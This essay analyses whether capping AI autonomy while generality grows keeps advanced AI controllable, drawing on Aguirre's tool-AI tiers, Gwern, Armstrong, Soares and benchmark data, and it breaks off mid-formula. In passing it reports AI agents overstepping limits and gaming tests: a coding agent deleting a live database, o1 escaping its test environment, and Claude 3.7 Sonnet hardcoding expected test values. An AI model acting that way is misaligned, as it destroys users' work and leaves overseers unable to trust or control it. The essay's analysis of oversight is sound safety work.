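# Can capping autonomy while scaling generality keep advanced AI controllable?

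## The proposal to build general AI that does not act on its own

Tool AI is artificial intelligence built to answer questions, draft plans or do bounded jobs while people make the important decisions. It is usually contrasted with an AI agent, which uses tools to take actions itself, such as running code or sending messages. Since the early 2010s, a number of researchers have argued that much of the danger in advanced AI comes from systems that act on their own, and that highly capable systems that don't would be far safer. If they are right, a society could keep most of the benefits of AI more safely by limiting how far it acts without a person. Such a limit is called an autonomy cap. Engineers can build it into a system, an operator can set it through permissions, or a legislature can write it into law.

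The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something nobody intended and nobody can correct it or switch it off. Engineers train modern AI on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what a system with broad abilities will do. A system that only advises may surprise them with a bad answer, but an agent may have acted on that answer before anyone sees it.

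Companies have meanwhile been building agents. Releases accelerated sharply in 2025 while the agents became more independent, and both trends continued into 2026. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and leading developers use AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems. An autonomy cap would now remove capabilities that customers already have.

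### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), is the most detailed recent version of the proposal. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, but he wrote the essay in his own name. He was still making the case in May 2026, in the institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). He argues against building AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence. Because people use the term so loosely, he offers another reading of its letters: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

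Autonomy here means independence of action. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and its capacity to learn new ones. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre calls it strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if the system is general, across a broad range of tasks. He also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it act independently.

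A system can be autonomous, general or highly capable without being the other two. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own, but it is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or capability. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is highly capable, but only at that game.

Systems with two of the properties are more useful but harder to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but can only drive. A personal assistant that is autonomous and general but has limited ability might run many kinds of errands unsupervised. A system that is general and intelligent but not autonomous, which researchers call an oracle, answers expert questions on almost any subject but takes no action itself.

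A missing property helps people limit the harm a system can do. A car that drives better than any human still cannot empty a bank account or copy itself to another computer, because it can only drive. The weak assistant will make mistakes, but its owner can usually spot and undo them. An oracle's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A system with all three properties has none of these safeguards, and Aguirre thinks such systems pose the most acute risk. For systems far above human ability, he asks the reader to picture a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does.

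He says that any AI outside the triple overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence can count as tool AI, provided that people engineer it to be controllable. Tool AI can still be dangerous, and he likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. It can also act alone, as a self-driving car does. Capping autonomy is one way to stay out of the overlap, and it attracts people because it is the only way that leaves both generality and intelligence free to grow.

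### From properties to risk tiers

Aguirre would turn the scheme into regulation by counting how many of the properties are strong. Several of his requirements depend on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
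| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case with national approval |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Nationally approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
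| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations per second in use | Ban until an international agreement lifts the ceiling | The same ban |

GPT-4, the 2023 language model that Aguirre counts as strong in generality alone, would fall in RT-1. An expert-level oracle would fall in RT-2, so its developer could register it, train it and argue for its safety afterwards. If the same system could also act on its own, it would move up to RT-3, and the developer would need permission before training it. The leading agents of 2026, which have expert-level skills in many fields and can work independently for long periods, look much like RT-3 systems.

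For RT-4, Aguirre instead proposes a hard limit on the computation behind any model's output, so a large enough system would reach the limit even if it never took an action. He set the training limit above the computation used to train any system by early 2025. He pairs these limits with a plan for stricter legal liability, from which developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim exemption.

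### What "strictly controllable" requires

Aguirre wants a good AI tool to be "strictly controllable" as well as to avoid the triple overlap, and he sets two conditions. One is that the system be designed so that people are deeply and centrally involved in what it does and do not hand over key decisions to it. In early 2025, he thought most AI systems already worked this way.

The other condition applies to whatever a system does by itself. Its developers must guarantee limits on the scope of its actions. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. The best reason to believe such a number would be a mathematical proof. A programmer states a property that a program should have, such as that a person can shut it down, and proves that the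 program has it. Aguirre reports that this works for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI-powered proof software will extend it to much longer programs, perhaps to AI systems themselves.

That hope was some way from being met when he wrote. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. Without that assurance, control depends on the people who are supposed to be centrally involved.

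### Where the idea came from and where it has gone

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool" AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He wrote that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate these steps in most software and leave out the execution. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts that Karnofsky had tried the idea on the investor Jaan Tallinn a year earlier, and argues that tools tend to turn into agents. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general ability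 as a property of a large collection of AI services, one of which develops new services. Agents would be one class of product among others, with no special role in driving progress.

Aguirre's scheme has since become part of an international research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reproduced his diagram in 2025, added examples such as a robotic lawn mower, which is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and listed one line of research for avoiding each property. A new edition in 2026 kept the diagram, the examples and the lines of research. Its more than a hundred contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes.

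The contributors rewrote the agenda's entry on autonomy. The 2025 version aimed to train systems that lack agency. A year later, the aim was to limit what an agent can do to the world, chiefly by "sandboxing", which means running the agent in a closed environment. In July 2025, an AI coding agent had deleted the live database of a project it was working on, which gave the contributors an example to point to. A cap on autonomy could mean either training systems without agency or restricting systems that have it, and these are quite different tasks. The scheme's place in the agenda is weak evidence that it works, because the contributors were choosing research topics and several of them came from the Future of Life Institute.

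### A bolder claim than Aguirre's

Aguirre would cap AI's general capability as well as its autonomy, using global limits on computation to hold capability at "approximately human level." Even then, he calls tool AI only "probably, in principle" manageable, and he applies that judgment to tools comparable with the best systems of early 2025.

He wants the extra limit because of systems that go beyond human level. He allows that expert-level systems might be manageable even if they were autonomous, because the world is already full of clever, independent people and more or less copes with them. Far beyond that level, he thinks human control comes close to a mathematical impossibility. He accepts that the limit would delay cures for diseases.

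Capping only autonomy, while generality and intelligence keep scaling, is therefore a bolder proposal than his. It would keep the medical and scientific gains that his ceiling gives up, but it would try to do with one restriction what his proposal does with two. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Autonomy is separable from generality.** Developers can keep widening what a system is able to do, and keep improving how well it does it, without also giving it the ability to act alone.
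2. **Supervising people stay in control.** Where a system does much of the work and a person approves, corrects or takes over, that person still determines what happens.
3. **The cap lasts.** Users' habits, product changes and competition do not wear the limit away once the system is in use.

**Conclusion:** capping autonomy while generality and intelligence scale keeps advanced AI controllable.

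The conclusion depends on every premise. If general ability brings the ability to act alone, a cap on autonomy is only a setting, and anyone who changes it has an agent. Aguirre partly concedes this in a note to his essay, where he writes that pushing hard on any of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

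Even if autonomy can be separated from generality, control could still fail. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI aides repeatedly give good advice. She cannot follow how they reach it, her rivals have similar aides, and in time her role shrinks to clicking "yes". His example concerns full AGI, but it does not depend on the aides taking actions themselves. An oracle, which the bolder proposal would allow to grow without limit, could put her in the same position.

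Competition also matters for the third premise. Aguirre expects it to push people into delegating more than they would like, and he already sees a mild form of this among students and commercial artists who use AI because others do. A company that honours a cap works more slowly and needs more human labour, and this disadvantage grows as the system behind the cap improves. The same improvement makes the supervisor's job harder, since she has more work to check and could have done less of it herself. Scaling generality, which makes the proposal attractive, therefore also puts growing strain on the cap and the supervision that are meant to make it safe.

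## What a cap on autonomy would limit

A developer could cap a model's autonomy by training it to be poor at working alone, withholding its tools, making it wait for approval, or trying to build it without aims of its own. Each method limits something different, although people call all of it "autonomy". The word "agent" is also used in different senses. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI defines agents by whether they finish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

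### Four meanings of autonomy

An AI system's *latent autonomy* is the independent action it could carry out if somebody changed its permissions or its scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds a model's outputs back to it and connects it to tools. For example, a system that helps a firm pay its suppliers might be able to work correctly through a month of invoices once someone linked it to the ledger and the bank. It would have that ability even while people could use it only through a chat window.

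*Access* covers the tools, data and permissions the system has. It may be able to read the ledger but not the bank account, or to send payments up to some limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, lists this separately in its glossary as "action space" and uses "autonomy" only for acting without human intervention.

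A system becomes more autonomous as the *human share of decisions* falls. This share is the fraction of consequential choices that a person makes or approves. If the system proposes 200 payments in a month and an accountant approves every one, the human share is 100 percent. If she approves only the ten largest, it is 5 percent.

A system has *goals of its own* when it pursues the same outcomes across different situations, whatever task its user sets. A payment system that makes the payments on a list and then stops is only doing its task. If it also hides an invoice from the auditors because an audit would slow payments down, it is pursuing fast payment where nobody asked it to. The experimental scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary autonomy partly in this sense, by changing how free an AI is to generate its own goals.

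*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent "autonomous" only if nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. By that definition, the payment system could run unattended for a year without being autonomous, as long as the firm could withdraw its mandate. It would be autonomous if the firm could not recall it, even if the firm had given it an ordinary goal. A cap is meant to keep that authority with people. Limits on latent ability, access, unsupervised decisions and goals are all means of doing so, but a firm could impose one of them and still lose the authority.

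Firms already set some of these limits separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives every agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. In their demonstration, a data-engineering agent has a high capability rating but a lower permission rating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the opposite combination, a system with broad permissions that performs poorly on long tasks.

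A cap on one kind of autonomy does not limit the others. An agent in a closed test environment has almost no access to the outside world, but it can take thousands of steps without approval. An agent that needs approval for every payment may still have access to the whole bank account, so one careless approval can empty it. AI designed to have no goals would still carry out a criminal's instructions if it had the tools. Singapore's framework for agents separates at least two of these limits, with limits on an agent's powers under one heading and checkpoints for human approval under another, as summarised in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026).

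Low latent autonomy, unlike the other limits, holds even if someone removes every other restriction. Zheng and colleagues use this capability rating as a ceiling on the rating for permitted autonomy, since no permission lets a system do what it is unable to do. An owner can still give a less capable system a bank password and leave it unsupervised, but the system's low capability limits how elaborate the resulting harm can be.

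### The "can easily be made to" test

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can, or "can easily be made to", perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight. A product can therefore qualify even if its current settings limit its autonomy. His examples are self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots. In March 2025, he gave image classifiers and GPT-4 as examples of systems that don't qualify.

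GPT-4 is a surprising omission, because programmers had been turning such models into agents for some time. Aguirre himself notes that "wrappers" can do this, and mentions AutoGPT, an early one. He probably left GPT-4 out because it was bad at long tasks. He attributes the tool-like behaviour of the models of that time largely to a lack of competence, and only partly to design.

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nobody catches the errors, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 97 percent per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 54 percent of the time, and a 200-step task about 0.2 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the 200-step task succeeds about 82 percent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never repairs its own, so it underestimates a model that checks its work. A model can thus go from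 failing Aguirre's test to passing it by becoming more reliable, with no change to its scaffold or permissions.

A developer might offer a leading model of late 2026 only as a chat assistant, with no tools and no activity between messages. Models of this class finish day-long software tasks inside a scaffold, so turning this one into an agent would take some ordinary software and a set of permissions. By Aguirre's test, it is already strongly autonomous. Because it is also general and expert in many fields, it would join the leading agents in his RT-3 tier, even if the developer promised to sell it only as a chat assistant. It would also not qualify for his liability exemption for "passive" AI, which covers only systems that remain very limited in their ability to act "even under modest modification".

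Current products suggest that turning a chat model into an agent takes only modest modification, and that most of the difference between the two lies in the product built around the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The same families power both chat assistants and agents that operate a web browser. Two products may use differently trained models from the same family, so this doesn't prove that any chat model would make a good agent.

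Aguirre doesn't specify for whom the change must be easy. It is nearly always easy for the developer, which has the model and the engineers. A customer with programming access can write a loop that feeds the model's answers back to it. A customer with only a chat window has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and paste in the results, so the system can work only as fast as she does. If only chat-window customers counted, the chat assistant might pass as weakly autonomous. But models also leak, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, so a regulator worried about the worst case would have to consider everyone.

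The test is this broad because a company can change a permission overnight, and a regulator who had looked only at the current product would then have approved a different one from the one in use. But this means a developer gets no credit for limiting its product's permissions. At the frontier, Aguirre's category of expert general systems that do not act would be nearly empty, unless someone could build a model that is good at almost everything except working alone. Regulators would also find the test hard to apply. A team that fails to turn a model into an agent may have written a poor scaffold, and the RT-3 rules apply before training, when there is no model to examine.

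### Autonomy as a choice of role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes this from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is larger when an agent has more tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it still has a great deal of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

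One thought experiment, meant to show that autonomy is a choice, varies only the user's role. The agent keeps the same model, tools and computer, and each time it gets the same request, which is to help its user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since late 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on demand | Plans and runs the whole project |
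| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its own part of it | Edits the plan, divides the work and takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expert knowledge | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
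| 5. Observer | Delivers the finished report and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch everything off |

The AI Agent Index website rates real products on this scale. Chat products are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms are at level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up an agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is in service, when an event such as an incoming message can start it without anyone's involvement. These ratings support Feng and colleagues, because related models appear at every level and their makers evidently chose the level. They support Aguirre equally, because companies make this choice so routinely that choosing a different level cannot be very difficult.

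The two schemes rate the chat-only assistant differently. Feng and colleagues would put it near the bottom of their scale, and Aguirre would call it strongly autonomous. The low rating is the useful one for deciding how closely to watch the product while using it, but it is a poor guide to what could happen after a change of settings. Feng and colleagues concede something close to this when discussing risk. They imagine a safety test in which a level 5 agent earns money by itself and a level 4 agent fails to, and they write that the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent would succeed after one simple approval.

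Feng and colleagues' method for measuring autonomy comes even closer to measuring ability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and rates it by the least help it needed. An agent that normally consults its user but could succeed without doing so would therefore rate as fully autonomous. An incapable agent whose owner leaves it running unwatched would get a low rating, although its autonomy is high by their original definition.

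In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) link capability and autonomy more deliberately. Their autonomy scale ranks the ways people and AI work together, whereas older scales for machines and their operators rank how much control a designer gives the computer. Its levels are no AI (level 0) and AI as a tool (1), consultant (2), collaborator (3), expert (4) and agent (5). The "consultant" on this scale is the AI, whereas at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues it is the user.

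For each style, Morris and colleagues predict how capable a system must be before people can adopt that style successfully. A competent narrow program is enough for a tool such as a grammar checker, but they expect full autonomy to need a general system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In their scheme, capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, but developers could still build AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, or grant it different levels in different settings.

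Morris and colleagues agree with Aguirre that capability makes autonomy possible, but they record how people actually use a system, while he classifies it by what it could easily become. They also leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI, whereas Aguirre includes it as the "A".

At the top level of autonomy defined by Morris and colleagues, a fully autonomous AI must act as people intend without continuous oversight and must know when to consult them. The level therefore marks the point at which full autonomy would work well. Before that point, by the end of 2025, companies were already selling browser agents that take on a whole task and leave the user little chance to intervene midway. A cap that took effect only when Morris and colleagues considered full autonomy unlocked would not have covered those products.

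### Hard cases

A cap on an AI's access or its share of decisions would not restrict a chatbot that has no access to anything and whose user makes every decision. But if the user follows all its advice and would have accepted any answer, the chatbot's output determines what happens. Zheng and colleagues account for this in their second-lowest permitted level, where an agent only advises but can still degrade people's decisions. Staufer and colleagues describe the same route to harm, in which a chatbot writes malicious code and a person runs it, whereas an agent could attack a website directly.

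One fix would be to count only the decisions that the user would have made differently if the advice had been bad. That number is much harder to obtain, because a record of 200 accepted recommendations could come either from a careful reader with a good adviser or from someone who accepts recommendations without reading them.

A model that works alone for hours on a mathematical proof and then prints it is hard to classify by the share of decisions humans make. It chooses thousands of steps without approval, but no step affects anything outside its workspace, and a person decides what to do with the result. Humans therefore make none of the decisions if each step counts as one, and all of them if only the use of the result counts. The model seems strongly autonomous by Aguirre's definition, because performing many-step tasks without oversight is enough, but it also resembles the passive oracles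 that he counts among the tools.

A cap on autonomy that exempted every system with text as its only output would treat all text alike, even though some kinds are easier to check than others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or have software do it, before anyone relies on it. A system working unsupervised for hours could also write a business plan or a long computer program, and no comparable check exists for most of those.

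A narrow trading bot is autonomous by almost any measure, since it places orders with real money and nobody approves the individual trades. Aguirre lists it among his examples, and Feng and colleagues would call its owner an observer. It fits Morris and colleagues' description of level 5, although they name only general systems as likely to unlock that level. Like the self-driving car, the bot can do harm only in its own field, yet a law that capped only autonomy would restrict it and allow a far more capable chat assistant.

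The last case is a coding agent that may read a company's files but not change them. Staufer and colleagues would not count it as an agent, because they require an agent to have write access to a computer. Its latent autonomy is that of its underlying model, and changing one setting would release it. Even with the restriction in place, if the agent may also read web pages, each request it sends can carry text out of the company, including text from a confidential file. Write access can be safer than read access. Zheng and colleagues treat changes to code as reversible when the software keeps every earlier version, unlike commands to a chemical plant.

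Permissions and approvals are visible from outside, but the descriptions of the chatbot, the proof-writing model and the coding agent are not enough to tell whether any of them has goals of its own. The table assumes that all three run on a leading model of 2026.

| Case | Latent autonomy | Access | Human share of decisions | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot whose advice the user always follows | High | Conversation only | All in form, almost none in effect | Unknown |
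| Model working alone on a proof | High | Its own workspace | None of the steps, all uses of the result | Unknown |
| Narrow trading bot | High in trading, none elsewhere | Orders on one account | No single trades, only the overall limits | One fixed objective, within trading only |
| Coding agent that reads but cannot write | High | Files, without the right to change them | Few of the reads, all of the changes | Unknown |

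## Whether general ability brings the ability to act alone

The trading bot shows that a system can be autonomous without being general. The first premise requires the reverse, a very general system with so little latent autonomy that lifting its restrictions would not produce a capable agent. The chatbot, the proof-writing model and the coding agent are not examples, because all three run on a leading 2026 model with high latent autonomy. But such models may have high latent autonomy only because the companies that train them have been trying to build agents.

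The premise that developers can cap autonomy while scaling generality faces a more serious problem if they cannot build general ability without autonomy. Acting could be part of how a system becomes intelligent. Or general competence and working alone could depend on the same skills, so that nobody can train one without the other. Researchers have argued for both possibilities, and test results from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to partly check them.

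### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The essayist Gwern argues first that agents are worth more than tools, because waiting for a person to approve each action takes time, and that delay matters more as the machine gets faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster.

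Suppose a ten-hour job consists of nine hours of work by an AI system and one hour of human review. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If a new model does the AI's part 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of which are review. Dropping the review would now make the job about twelve times faster. For a gain of that size, an owner might accept an agent that does somewhat worse work.

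Gwern adds that the person can become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, by his account, players increasingly won because their opponents made human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

What owners will want, like the commercial pressure already visible in AI products, is a reason to doubt that a cap will last. It doesn't bear on the first premise, because owners could have a strong motive to remove the reviewer even if the system couldn't work without her.

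Gwern's other argument, which does bear on this question, is that choosing its own actions makes a system more intelligent. He defines actions broadly, to include much more than steps like sending an email. A neural network answering a single question can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to compute and whether to look something up. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next. A system can also choose settings for the design of another network, or run experiments in the outside world.

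Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a part fails. If she tests the middle setting and keeps halving the remaining range, she needs about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A colleague who receives the results of randomly chosen tests would usually need hundreds to find the exact setting. Gwern notes the same effect in statistics, where researchers who look at results as they arrive can often stop a trial early.

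He also offers a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and just give answers, so a tool is a special case of an agent. The best agent must therefore do at least as well as the best tool, and it does better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern acknowledges that the two could tie. The proof also doesn't test the premise, because it shows that an agent can behave like a tool, whereas a cap is at risk if someone can turn a tool into an agent.

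A cap could allow most of the choices on his list. A model that decides which clause of a contract to reread has chosen an action, but it has changed nothing outside itself. Only the experiments and the searches for outside information need access to the world, and a person could carry those out on the system's advice. The system would still learn, but more slowly.

It is easier to limit the actions a system can take than what it learns from practice. A system that learns to look for a proof by trying a step, checking it and backing up when it fails also learns much of what an agent needs to fix a faulty computer program. If skill at choosing steps carries over in this way, training a model to think well also trains it to act.

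### A tool that recommends its own promotion

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI tool that only proposes plans. A user asks it for the best way to reach some goal with her resources, which include money, influence and the AI itself. Because the AI may be the most capable thing she controls, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could have her copy the software into another design, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and follow its advice.

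In the comments on the post, one critic answered that tools are passive, and that a user can tell one to suggest a plan and stop. Someone replied that this instruction stops the tool but doesn't limit what the plan contains. Critics also objected that earlier tools had never turned themselves into agents. A defender of the argument said that it certainly holds in a toy example, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

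"Make me an agent" is good advice only if the tool would be a competent agent. A system that loses track of its task after twenty steps would fail at the goal, and a good planner would predict that. Armstrong's argument therefore assumes latent autonomy and cannot show that generality produces it.

Where latent autonomy does exist, the argument does not require the AI to plot. If a firm in 2026 asks a chat assistant for the cheapest way to pay its suppliers, the assistant could honestly answer that the firm should connect an AI agent to its accounts. That answer would give the firm a reason to lift the cap on autonomy, even though the assistant had stayed within it.

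### Long tasks and persistence

Nate Soares links competence to independence more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argues that something always goes wrong in work such as a large, novel engineering project, so whoever completes it has to assess the situation, get around each obstacle and return to pursuing the goal.

Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The definition does not specify what happens inside the system. A blender does not want to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He finds the link between doing long tasks and wanting almost a tautology under this definition, though he also labels his post "vague".

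He later wrote a book on AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the site, adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the problem. Nobody had asked for either behavior, but these are isolated incidents and do not measure how initiative grows with ability.

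Critics of Soares replied that a system can pursue an outcome even if the model inside it does not. For example, a program could ask a language model, each time something goes wrong, how one might still reach a certain outcome, and then carry out the answer. The system as a whole keeps steering towards that outcome, but the model only answers questions, and would do the same if the program were pursuing the opposite outcome. Critics also doubted that Soares's argument applies to design. Designing a rocket involves fewer surprises than managing its construction, so a system might design one superbly with little persistence.

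The separation between a model and the program that runs it matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI with its own goals. But it doesn't reduce the concern about latent autonomy, because a program can turn a question-answering model into an agent by calling it in a loop.

The point about design is more useful to the proposal, but it relies on a narrower meaning of "general". A system might be very general and still unable to run a project if generality covers only questions, plans and designs. But if generality covers everything that experts do over several months, the system must be able to recover from setbacks by itself, which is most of what working alone requires. A developer who keeps a model bad at long tasks therefore limits its generality as well as its autonomy.

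### Where two replies break the chain

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but he rejects Gwern's claim about where intelligence comes from. He thinks the best way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a model to predict static data, such as existing text. He calls the resulting model an "intelligence forklift". He estimates that prediction took 99.9 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, a language model that powered early versions of ChatGPT, and says a light "adapter" then turned the model into a chatbot.

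If Barak is right, a developer can give a system most of its intelligence without ever letting it practise acting. That would answer Gwern's objection that tool AIs would be less intelligent, but it makes a cap look weaker. If turning the underlying model into a chatbot took only a thousandth of the computation, turning it into an agent may also take little computation, and anyone who had the model could do it.

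His estimate also describes an older way of training. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This training is much closer to what Gwern had in mind.

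Drexler denies that general ability requires a general agent. He describes a collection of AI services that each do a bounded job and then stop. The collection can be general even though no service in it pursues a long-term goal.

A long task still needs something to divide up the work, notice when a part fails and reassign it. If people do this, they keep the important decisions, but their work limits how fast the whole task can go, as Amdahl's law describes. If another service does it, that service supplies the persistence in Soares's argument, and the collection of services could act alone as soon as someone gave it access. Bounded parts are safer to use separately, but a regulator applying Aguirre's test would have to look at what they can do together.

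### Do benchmarks find a separate agentic skill?

If the ability to act were separate from general ability, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, looked for this pattern in its collection of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

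The first component accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were similar. For example, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, had a weight of 0.23. A model that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others, so Epoch AI interpreted this component as general capability.

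The second component looked agentic, but it was only slightly larger than random data would have produced.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
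| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". The remaining components were consistent with noise. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to strengthen any pattern already in the other scores.

A single large component could arise in two kinds of world. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and models improve at everything because developers pay for each improvement separately. The first premise is much easier to defend in a contingent world, because a developer could decline to pay for agentic skill. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern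 as slight evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A model's rank on one benchmark is also a fair guide to its rank on another, even in a different category. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

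Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. Height and vocabulary are correlated among children for the same reason, since older children are taller and know more words. The scores show that agentic and other skills have grown together, but not what would happen to a model whose developer worked on only one of them.

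The gap is wider in statistical models that include more than one skill. In August 2026, analysts fitted four skills to a larger set of benchmarks and to human scores. One was an agentic skill, the ability to work through long tasks. Leading AI models had passed every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on the agentic skill. However, the analysts had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test and test-taker, and needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer. They also thought that the science tests mostly reward breadth of recall. The leading models gained broad knowledge well before the ability to work alone, but they kept improving at both.

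*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tries to divide the ability to work alone into simpler parts: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. A simple test of adaptability, taken from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. The result is preliminary, and differences in the models' ages could inflate this correlation too. If it holds, it is a problem for the proposal, because Aguirre's definition of generality includes the capacity to learn new tasks, and a developer could hardly remove adaptability while keeping that capacity.

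### How long a task a model can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to latent autonomy. It puts a model in a scaffold, gives it tasks and lets it work without help. It rates the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person needs, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written so that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

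1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

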